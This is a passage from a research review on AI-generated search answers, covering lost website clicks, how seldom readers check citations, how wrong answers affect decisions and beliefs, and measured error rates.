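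The estimate depends on the assumption that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without Overviews. Anything else that changed for English readers after May 2024, such as a faster move to chatbots, would count as part of the effect. The researchers found no significant sign of an earlier divergence. When they compared English with Japanese articles instead, over a shorter period, the estimated fall was 16.5%. They consider Japanese a poorer match, which is reasonable, but the difference between the estimates suggests that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

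The fall of nearly 40% applies only to searches where an Overview appeared, while Wikipedia's 5% fall is an average over all readers of the English edition, including those who never saw one. If 40% of the traffic was American and an Overview reduced clicks to Wikipedia by 40%, Overviews on about a third of the relevant American searches would produce a 5% loss. This is only a rough check, partly because Google launched Overviews in other countries during the same year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest that Wikipedia may lose less than other sites.

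### Google's reply on clicks

Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning those after which people don't quickly go back. She gave no figures for either claim. She also argued that people now search more and ask longer questions, which creates more chances to click.

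Total clicks can stay stable while clicks per search fall if people search enough to make up for it, but that didn't happen in the experiment. Among those who stayed for the full two weeks, people who saw Overviews made about 16 outside clicks from the affected searches, and people who didn't made between 23 and 24. Both groups searched about the same number of times, although the estimate is imprecise. The difference could be anywhere from 12 fewer searches per person to 22 more, on an average of about 98. Two weeks may also be too short to reverse a habit of searching more that people have built up over a year or two.

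An experiment at *The Washington Post* shows that the mechanism Reid describes can work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's own search engine in the autumn of 2024. Some saw a generated answer with up to five cited articles above the usual results. These readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles each. Every further search on a newspaper's site leads back to the same newspaper, but Lee and colleagues point out that more searching on Google may just keep people on Google.

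The visits that Overviews prevented seem to have been much like any others. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that, in the June revision of the experiment, people stayed on websites for about as long, and returned to their search about as often, whether or not they had been seeing Overviews. Reid has said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. If so, the visits that remained should have been longer on average.

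Google has since begun to give website owners click figures for their own sites in AI Overviews and AI Mode. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports an early check of ten sites, in which people clicked less than half as often from these features as from ordinary search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) describes more varied results, with some owners seeing equal or better rates from the AI features. These comparisons have the same weakness as Pew's, since the AI features appear for different queries.

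### What a lost click means

A search that ends without a click may have failed, or the user may have found the answer on the results page, which is called "good abandonment". Microsoft has tried to tell the two apart. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges watched recordings of complete search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded.

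| | Judged successful | Judged unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a click | 4,684 (93.5%) | 325 (6.5%) |
| Queries without a click | 1,008 (53.2%) | 887 (46.8%) |

Hwang and colleagues deliberately included many difficult sessions, so their rates don't represent search in general and don't show that about half of the clicks lost to Overviews were good abandonment.

The researchers used the judgments to train a model that predicts from a person's behaviour whether a query succeeded. If the person didn't click on anything, the model treats the query as more likely to have succeeded when they spent time on the results page, didn't scroll far down it and didn't rephrase the question as if struggling. The Session Success Rate is the share of queries in a session that the model classes as successful, so a session with three successful queries out of four scores 0.75.

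The model is useful but far from reliable. On queries without a click, its balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, was 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.45 for an earlier rule. Microsoft uses the new measure alongside others to judge changes to its search engine. In one test of a new ranking model, clicks rose but predicted good abandonment fell, a trade-off that measuring clicks alone would have missed.

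Clicks are ambiguous too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, note that search companies have usually treated a long visit to a page as a good sign. After an AI Overview, a long visit may mean that the Overview left something out and the person had to look elsewhere, or that the Overview made them curious.

### Clicks and verification

Microsoft's measure of success doesn't show whether people got correct answers. The judges inferred success from people's behavior without asking them whether they had what they needed, so someone who believed a false answer would probably count as successful. The unchanged satisfaction scores in Agarwal and Sen's experiment have the same limitation, because people who don't know that an answer is wrong have no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

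Fewer clicks do not necessarily mean less checking. People usually click a search result to get an answer rather than to check one. If they read one page and accept what it says, they have not verified anything, and an Overview that replaces that visit substitutes one unchecked source for another.

People have to open more than one source to compare them in full, and the experiment suggests that few did so in a single search, even without Overviews. In the June figures, 46% of searches with the Overview hidden led to at least one outside click, and the average was 0.62 clicks per search. Subtracting the first clicks leaves 0.16 per search, so at most 16% of searches can have led to two or more. With the Overview visible, the same calculation gives at most 10%. People could still have compared sources over several searches or by reading the extracts on the results page.

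A reader can check an Overview with a single click, because they already have an answer to compare with the page. But 73% of these searches led to no outside click, and in Pew's data people went straight to one of the first three cited sources on only 1% of visits. So people must rarely have checked an Overview against the full text of its sources, and some who did click were surely looking for something else.

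People who visit fewer sources also have fewer chances to notice errors by accident. Google, for example, reversed a study's finding about abortion and infection. Someone who opened the study, even just to check how many women took part, might have noticed the mistake.

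## How often do readers check a generated answer, and what makes them do it?

Readers seldom use the citations beside a generated answer to check it, though some check in other ways. In two experiments that recorded citation use, people looked at the citations for a tenth of answers in one and less than a quarter in the other. In a third experiment, which tracked every page people opened, they opened another page for nearly two-thirds of answers. People in that experiment checked right answers about as often as wrong ones.

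Few researchers have measured checking directly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in the paper's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification. Researchers often infer checking from people's final decisions, which is unreliable because someone can reject a wrong answer without checking it, or check it and still believe it.

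### Three measurements of checking

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as small bracketed numbers. Moving the mouse over a number revealed a web address.

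Participants with citations did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people in these groups, 83 did it at least once, and they averaged only about two answers each. An address can show that a citation leads to an irrelevant site, but people have to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim, so the share of answers they compared with the cited pages must have been lower than 9.8%.

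Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and judge their accuracy. The researchers didn't mention the references. Although their task was to judge accuracy, the students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even though some of the chatbots cited poor sources. Twelve students are too few to rank nine chatbots or to give a precise rate, and Ouyang and Narechania call the study preliminary.

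In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied checking that went beyond the chatbot's own citations. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question. Three answers were right and three were wrong, in a random arrangement. Participants could click a button to search Google for the question, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

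On each question, 62% to 64% of participants opened at least one page, counting other chatbots and AI summaries, and about 55% opened a page that wasn't an AI tool. The chatbot's answers included working links, but the linked pages made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited. People who wanted to check an answer nearly always ran a new search.

| Study | Task | What counted as a check | Rate |
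|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Rate answers to your own questions | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots | Hovering over or clicking a reference | Below 25% on every chatbot |
| Yazan and colleagues | Answer hard questions with a chatbot's help | Opening any other page | 62% to 64% per question |

The last row suggests that the other two may miss a lot of checking. Someone in Ding's experiment who doubted an answer and searched for it in another tab would have counted as not checking. A new search can also expose an error that the cited page repeats.

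### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan and colleagues found that people tended to check either every answer or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a non-AI page for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and the other 54 did so for some. By a standard calculation from the published figures, differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation in checking that the study's statistical model left unexplained. The rest was variation in the same person's checking from one question to another.

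Many participants checked the chatbot's answers, but whether an answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether they opened a non-AI page (p = 0.92).

When asked how they had decided what to believe, 115 people said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. About half as many, 54, opened non-AI pages for some questions but not others. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but people may be less selective than they think. One participant, who used ChatGPT throughout the day, wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it".

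People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a non-AI page. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that people had before the task, but measured it afterward. Someone who had just caught the chatbot making mistakes would probably report less trust, so checking may have caused some of the distrust.

The same problem affects Ding's finding that people who checked a citation rated the answer as less trustworthy. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people check because they already have doubts. But participants rated the answers after they had the chance to check, and some had just discovered that a citation led to an unrelated website.

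Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model". Those who knew more of the terms were no more likely to check the chatbot's answer by opening other pages, but they were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging conflicting sources once they had found them.

### What citations do to trust

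A citation makes an answer easier to check, but it also makes the answer look more reliable to people who don't check it. In Ding's experiment, participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Ding and colleagues replaced the real citations shown to some participants with random ones taken from other people's questions. They report that even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Answers whose random citations people had checked were rated 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the gain in trust from a random citation seems to have disappeared once people checked it. However, this comparison rests on a small number of answers, from people who may have been more sceptical to begin with.

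Random and valid citations both appeared as a number in brackets, so readers could not tell them apart without hovering over them. The difference in trust must therefore have come from people who checked or from chance differences between the groups. People who checked may also have given later answers lower ratings, which would have added to the difference.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how links affect trust on a much larger scale, with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. They rated whether each response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Reference links raised trust, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or invented ones.

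Links had a larger effect on trust among people without a college degree. They clearly raised trust on three topics (inflation, civilian oversight of police, and whether AI will replace jobs) but not on the other six, which included vaccines and healthcare. It would therefore be risky to assume from this experiment that a false link makes medical advice more convincing.

People who saw answers with links clicked more and spent longer on the task than people who saw the same kind of answer without links. Some of them evidently looked at the references, but too few noticed the bad ones to lower the average rating. Li and Aral also found that people with more trust in the answers clicked more but spent less time on them. In Ding's experiment, by contrast, hovering over a citation was associated with lower trust.

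People also seem to prefer answers with irrelevant citations when they compare chatbots for themselves. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations in which people put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots and could vote for the better reply. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used software to judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. In their model of user preference, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with preference. These are correlations, and a reply with many citations may be better in other ways, but users apparently valued an irrelevant source almost as much as a supporting one.

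Citations matter less when people think they can judge the answer themselves. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) compared several ways of explaining where an answer came from. Showing the supporting passages raised trust the most, but only on factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, participants largely ignored the passages, and some who felt sure of their own knowledge dismissed them.

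Chatbots that cite sources more often are not always more accurate, so readers shouldn't trust an unopened citation just because a chatbot cites often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots and found that GPT-5 gave citations in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a general relationship between citing more and being more accurate.

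### Can the few who check warn everyone else?

Links can protect even people who never click them, because a few readers will check and can report mistakes, but this protection is weaker when few people see the answer. Suppose 1% of readers open the source, roughly the rate for AI Overviews in Pew's browsing data, and 80% of those notice a mistake. Each reader then has a 0.8% chance of catching it. The chance that at least one of *n* readers catches it is 1 − 0.992ⁿ, which reaches 90% after about 290 readers. For a popular question, someone will probably notice within hours. For a false report that a small restaurant has closed, seen by 20 people, the chance is only about 15%.

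Warning other readers about a mistake is harder with a generated answer than with a newspaper article. A newspaper's readers all see the same article, so one correction can reach them all. A generated answer can change with the wording of the question, and the next person may get the same mistake in different words. Readers can send feedback to the operator, but this helps others only if the operator acts on it.

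Li and Aral's experiment gives some evidence of what would happen if readers could see each other's verdicts. The researchers showed some answers with a figure for the share of users who had found them helpful, which they chose at random from 5% to 35% for negative feedback and from 65% to 95% for positive. People trusted answers with negative feedback less than those with positive feedback, so they seem to pay attention to such warnings.

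Real votes might not provide the warning, though. Suppose 100 people read a wrong answer, 10 check it, and 8 of those find the mistake. If everyone votes and the other 92 are satisfied, the answer scores 92%, which counted as positive feedback in the experiment. Even if all 8 voted against it, the score would fall below 35% only if no more than 4 of the other 92 voted. Annoyed readers may well be more likely to vote, but this example is invented, so it can't show whether enough of them would.

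### When is a check worth the time?

A simple model helps to explain why a sensible reader might leave most answers unchecked. It is an illustration and doesn't come from data on real readers. A reader gains by checking when

p × q × L > c

A check is worthwhile if *p × q × L* is at least *c*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on the wrong answer, and *c* is the effort of checking, in the same units as *L*. The smallest loss that makes a check worthwhile is therefore *c ÷ (p × q)*.

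Suppose a check takes two minutes and the reader values their time at $20 an hour, so *c* is $0.67. If 9% of answers are wrong and a check reveals 80% of errors, the threshold is 0.67 ÷ (0.09 × 0.8), or about $9. Someone deciding which film to watch could reasonably skip the check, while someone booking a non-refundable hotel room should do it. If only 3% of answers are wrong, the threshold rises to about $28.

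More accurate answers therefore make checking less worthwhile. The table shows this effect for 1,000 questions with invented stakes, assuming that readers know the error rate and check only when doing so is worth the effort.

| Loss if the reader acts on a wrong answer | Questions | Errors acted on when 9% are wrong | Errors acted on when 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 600 | 54 (nobody checks) | 18 (nobody checks) |
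| $15 | 250 | 4.5 (everyone checks) | 7.5 (nobody checks) |
| $50 | 150 | 2.7 (everyone checks) | 0.9 (everyone checks) |
| Total | 1,000 | 61.2 | 26.4 |

Readers act on fewer errors with the more accurate engine, but they also catch a smaller share of the errors it makes. Per 1,000 answers, they catch about 29 of 90 errors (32%) when 9% of answers are wrong, and about 4 of 30 (12%) when 3% are wrong.

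For the $15 questions, the number of errors that readers act on rises from 4.5 to 7.5 because they have stopped checking. Readers still gain overall, since they lose another $45 but save about $167 worth of time. Others harmed by the errors, such as a restaurant that loses customers because of a false answer, get none of that saved time.

The value of *q* depends on the error and on how the reader checks, and it is zero when the only page they open contains the same mistake. If a check catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold doubles. The model leaves out checks that lead a reader to reject a correct answer.

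### Do readers behave as the model predicts?

The model predicts more checking when more is at stake, but there is little direct evidence on this. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared different kinds of content in the same experiment, for example to see whether people scrutinise medical answers more closely than trivial ones. Experiments on AI advice more broadly have had mixed results.

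In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people were asked to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, with advice from an AI system that was right in 28 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was life-threatening and the promised bonus was £4.50. For the other, it was mild and the bonus was £1.50. People in the high-stakes group took longer over their decisions but followed wrong advice more often. They could consult a tutorial on the symptoms but couldn't look up the right diagnosis for a picture, so the task was quite different from checking an answer against its source. The two groups rated the diagnosis as about equally important, which suggests that the story and the bonus didn't change how much people cared.

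*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments with results closer to the model's prediction. When money was at stake, people asked for AI advice less often, were less willing to rely on it and were more likely to answer correctly. Higher stakes can apparently make people more careful with AI, but people who ask for less advice don't necessarily check the advice they get.

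The accuracy bonus of £0.10 per question was too small to explain the high rate of checking in Yazan's experiment. Even a participant who knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, and that a search would always reveal the error, would have gained only £0.05 on average by checking. At the study's pay rate of £12.50 an hour, participants earned that much in about 14 seconds. They probably checked because they wanted to be right or thought that the researchers expected it. One could add these motives to *L*, but the model would then make no firm prediction until somebody measured them.

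The model more easily explains why some people always checked and others never did. All six questions carried the same small bonus, and people were about equally likely to open other pages for each, although some questions were much harder than others. If people differ in how much they trust chatbots or dislike searching, the model would also predict that many always check and many never do. To separate habit from calculation, researchers would have to give the same people questions with very different stakes.

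Readers also need some idea of how often answers are wrong. Yazan's participants were more likely to open non-AI pages when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, as the model predicts. But they gave this opinion after answering, so it may partly reflect what they had found. They also checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, so they can't have been very good at judging which answers were likely to be wrong.

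Using an assistant repeatedly may not improve that sense. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. This is a problem for the model because checking is one of the main ways to get feedback, so people who never check may never learn that they need to.

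The difficulty of checking clearly matters in some circumstances. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes how poor connections, expensive mobile data and paywalls make it slower and harder to verify an answer. In the example above, increasing the time for a check from two minutes to four would raise the threshold from about $9 to about $19. But difficulty alone can't explain why Ding's participants ignored nine citations out of ten, since hovering over a number takes a second or two. They may have thought that a web address wouldn't tell them much, or they may not have considered that the answer could be wrong.

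An answer's tone seems to affect whether people believe it more than whether they check it. Yazan's experiment compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" People checked about equally often with both, but when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that they agreed with it were roughly twice as high for the warm version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth sways people who have found conflicting sources and don't know which to believe. This is plausible, but the evidence isn't strong (p = 0.03), and warmth didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers.

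Polished work may put people off checking. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that when its chatbot Claude produced a finished item, such as a document or a small app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. The company analysed almost 10,000 conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*. These figures cover only what happened in the conversation, so they would miss users who tested an app by running it or checked a document later.

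### Laboratory tasks and ordinary searches

Several features of these experiments probably made people check more than they usually would. Ouyang and Narechania's students had to judge accuracy. Yazan's participants had a search button beside every question and knew an extension was recording their visits. Most people who began that survey quit after learning they had to install the extension, so those who remained may not be typical. The chatbot was also wrong half the time, which gave anyone who caught an early mistake a reason to keep checking.

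In other ways, ordinary searchers have more reason to check. Few people care which country has the most forest per person, but a searcher may care a great deal whether two medicines are safe to take together. Searchers can also check an answer later without meaning to. Someone who gets a train time from a chatbot will see the timetable when they buy the ticket, and no experiment described here would have recorded that as a check.

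Checks may also work better outside the laboratory. In Yazan's experiment, people who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate, but the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict and used common mistakes from search results as the wrong options. Many everyday questions are easier to settle. For example, a reader can find out when a museum closes from its website alone.

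People who consulted more AI tools tended to be more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second tool as a check. But the same people were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several tools rather than from consulting them. Two chatbots can also repeat a mistake from the same page.

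## What do wrong answers do to people's beliefs and decisions?

Most people who receive a wrong generated answer act on it, and they do much worse than people who have only a list of links. In an experiment on choosing a car, the share of correct decisions fell from 93% to 47% on a task that the answering tool often got wrong. In an experiment on medical questions, a wrong AI Overview cut that share from 66% to 43%. Right answers can halve the time a decision takes. Whether people gain overall depends mainly on how often the answer is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

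### Choosing a car

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, all at Microsoft, asked 90 people in the United States to buy vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. They reported the experiments in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) and presented the same experiments at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), so the later paper also describes the technology of early 2023.

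Participants compared five pairs of SUVs and chose the one in each pair with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine that returned links from Bing, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which answered in sentences and gave no sources. The first four comparisons involved popular models that the tool usually got right. The fifth included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomiest vehicle look like the smallest.

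| | Links | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four easy comparisons | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the 4Runner comparison | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The three-point difference on the easy comparisons could be due to chance. The difference on the 4Runner comparison is far too large to be chance, but the experiment was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 98%, rather than exactly 93%.

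According to the published breakdown, the tool gave a wrong answer to 27 of the 51 people who used it, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. The other 24, the 47% who chose correctly, had all received a right answer, so that figure overstates how well participants spotted the tool's mistakes. Most people who pasted in the whole question got the wrong answer, while those who reworded it or split it into parts often got the right one.

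Nobody who saw the wrong figure questioned it, even though it was strangely small for the cargo space of a large SUV. Participants could have asked again, since they were allowed up to ten searches per comparison. They rated the tool about as reliable as the other group rated the search engine. But the tool gave no links to open, so checking was harder than it would be with an AI Overview today.

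### Marking the doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a visible warning would make people ask again. All 120 participants used a generated-answer tool, this time built on the older GPT-3, which could provide a probability for each word it generated. For one group, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less. A second group also saw the more probable measurements highlighted in green, and a third saw no highlighting.

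On the difficult task, a comparison that the tool was likely to get wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. The improvement came mostly from follow-up queries. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful second question, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On an easy task, 5 of 24 people with highlighting did so. Highlighting therefore led people to ask again mainly when they needed to, which is better than making them doubt every answer.

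The experiment's conditions made errors easier to catch and correct than they may be in ordinary use. The researchers had supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult task, so anyone who asked again could get the right figure, but an ordinary answer engine may repeat its mistake. The wrong measurements also tended to be ones to which the model had given a low probability, and this method would colour an error green if the model were confident in it.

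Over 40% of participants who saw highlighting still chose the wrong vehicle. Aral and colleagues recommend such signals, saying they reduce overreliance "without sacrificing speed". This is slightly overstated, since Spatharioti and colleagues report that the follow-up queries added some time.

### Medical questions

Bink and colleagues ran an experiment with deliberately wrong AI Overviews. Participants also had links, as people looking up a treatment usually do. They were asked whether antioxidants help with female infertility, melatonin with jet lag, or traction with back pain. With ten ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% when there was a wrong Overview.

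The damage was smaller than in the car experiment, perhaps because people could see and open other results. Participants whose searches were more general may also never have seen the wrong answer, so the experiment probably understates the effect of reading one.

People who saw the wrong Overview were about as confident as those who saw only links, averaging 5.27 and 5.33 on a seven-point scale. But only 64% of them opened at least one result, compared with 85% of the links-only group. Across the whole experiment, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, and those who didn't were right 40% of the time. Opening results may not explain all of that gap, because people who open them may differ from those who don't, and the links-only group was more likely to open one and also had no wrong Overview to mislead them.

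Among participants who had the coaching chatbot as well as the wrong Overview, 52.2% answered correctly. Bink and colleagues describe this as matching the group with links because the difference was not statistically significant under their strict threshold. But the share was almost 14 percentage points lower than in the group with links, and the sample is too small to show that the two groups did equally well.

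Errors were also common with ordinary search, where about a third of people who saw only links got the answer wrong. Across all groups, 89% were right about melatonin, for which the correct answer is yes, but only 42% were right about antioxidants and 33% about traction, for which it is no. The search results contained about twice as many extracts with only a yes answer as with only a no answer. Of people's first clicks, 56% went to a yes-only extract and under 2% to a no-only extract.

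The researchers' statistical model implies that a little under half of people who saw only links would answer the traction question correctly, compared with fewer than one in five who saw the wrong Overview. An accurate Overview could help someone in a hurry more than a page of results that mostly favor the wrong answer. The experiment can't show how much more, because no group saw an accurate Overview.

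### Attitudes to debated subjects

A summary can also change people's opinions without adding any information to the page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The sample matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation. The researchers, a different team from the one that audited AI Overviews, registered their main hypotheses in advance.

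Every page had twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. One group of 396 people saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote the summaries from the results on the page, but the researchers told it to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

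Participants then rated the practice, their own intentions and a related policy on six-point scales. The table shows how far each kind of summary shifted these ratings toward its own position, compared with the group that saw no summary. The figures in brackets are Cohen's *d*, the same difference in standard deviations.

| | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the practice | 0.38 points (0.25) | 0.40 points (0.27) |
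| Intention to do it | 0.15 points (0.09) | 0.35 points (0.21) |
| Views on policy | 0.06 points (0.04) | 0.34 points (0.23) |

A *d* of 0.25 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. That change is modest for one reader, but it came from a single page and could matter across a large audience.

There is good evidence that both the harms-only and the benefits-only summaries shifted people's attitudes. Xu and colleagues also report that summaries affected intentions and policy views, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the harms-only version. The effects of the benefits-only version on these two outcomes are indistinguishable from zero. The differences between the two versions could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that harms-only summaries are more persuasive.

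Moving the summary to the middle of the page weakened its effect on attitudes but did not remove it. The published figures imply that a harms-only summary shifted attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. For a benefits-only summary, the shifts were about 0.45 and 0.30, a difference that was not significant on its own. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. The experiment showed the same summary in different positions, which the click experiment on AI Overviews did not do, but it did not measure clicks.

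Benefits-only summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the subject and on those who said they trusted AI more. Participants rated their knowledge and trust after seeing the page, so the summary could have influenced their answers. The pattern is still plausible, and it resembles the result of the snippet experiment, in which people who were unsure of a medical answer were the most easily misled.

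Participants in this experiment couldn't click on the results, and the web addresses were invented, so they had no familiar publishers to guide them. The researchers also measured opinions right after participants read the page, and the effect may fade. The most important limit is that the summaries were one-sided by design. An Overview that set out both the benefits and the harms might have changed opinions very little. The experiment shows that a slanted summary can shift opinions even when the results around it are balanced, but finding out how often engines produce such summaries would require auditing them.

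### Learning less from the same facts

Even accurate summaries may leave people with shallower knowledge. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes seven experiments by Melumad and Yun on what people learn from generated summaries and from web links. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was also shorter and more similar from person to person.

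People who used ChatGPT may have given thinner advice simply because it gave them less information. To test this, the researchers gave 1,979 people the same material, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary, and the difference remained. Another experiment compared Google's links with its AI Overviews, and people again gave thinner advice after reading the summaries. This was also true when the summaries included live links.

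The summaries also affected people who had never seen them. In a further experiment, 1,501 people judged the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice based on summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

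This is good evidence that people write poorer advice after reading a summary, but weaker evidence that they know less, because a short text may reflect low effort as much as shallow knowledge. The researchers paid participants the same whatever they wrote, so someone who had read a summary may have seen little reason to do more than pass it on. A knowledge test some weeks later would better distinguish the two explanations.

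Some evidence is more favorable to generative AI. Bink and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which people who had generative AI alongside ordinary search learned more, at least when tested immediately, though they used the search results less. Melumad and Yun themselves accept that language models are efficient, and they think the main disadvantage is in learning how to do things. Someone who asks when to plant tomatoes, for example, may need only the date.

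### Setting the time saved against the errors

The car experiment gives enough figures for a rough estimate of whether generated answers leave people better off. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions like those in the experiment. With links, they get 92.3 right. With generated answers, they get 95.3% right when the answer is right and none when it is wrong, since all 27 people who received a wrong answer followed it. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, the number of correct decisions is

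95.3 × (1 − *e*)

This equals 92.3 when *e* is about 3%. Generated answers save the person time either way, but they lead to more mistakes if *e* is higher than that and fewer if it is lower.

The time saved is 1.8 minutes per decision, or three hours per 100 decisions, worth $60 at $20 an hour. Dividing $60 by the number of extra mistakes per 100 decisions gives the break-even cost of each mistake.

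| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct decisions with links | Correct decisions with generated answers | Break-even cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3 | 94.3 | None (fewer mistakes) |
| 4% | 92.3 | 91.5 | About $74 |
| 11% | 92.3 | 84.8 | About $8 |

The second and third rates come from Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews. They found that 4.1% of claims conflicted with the cited page and another 7.0% did not appear in the text they could retrieve. These rates are only stand-ins because they measure whether sources support individual claims, and one answer may contain many claims.

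At an error rate of 4%, relying on generated answers is worth the risk for choosing a film or a recipe, but probably not for the task in the experiment, because a business that buys the wrong vehicle could easily lose more than $74.

The result depends heavily on the three-point advantage on easy comparisons, which may not be real. If people do equally well with links and with right answers, the break-even cost at a 4% error rate falls from $74 to about $16. If checking let people recover from half of the wrong answers, the break-even cost at an 11% error rate would rise from $8 to about $30, before counting the time spent checking.

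People already compared vehicles well using links, so a right answer could improve their accuracy only a little, while a wrong one could reduce it a lot. The medical questions left more room for improvement, because a third of people got them wrong without an Overview. If an accurate Overview had raised the share of correct answers by 5 percentage points, and a wrong one had lowered it by 23 points as in the experiment, Overviews could have been wrong up to 18% of the time before people did worse on average than without them. Generated answers can therefore help most with questions that people search badly, but people also find it hard to notice wrong answers to those questions.

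## How often are the answers wrong, and how do errors get in and spread?

Google's AI Overviews correctly answered about 91% of the difficult factual questions in a February 2026 test for *The New York Times*. Other researchers have found problems in from 4% of claims to more than a third of answers. The figures vary mainly because some researchers check answers against the truth and others check them against the pages they cite. A long answer also has more chances to contain a mistake than a single claim.

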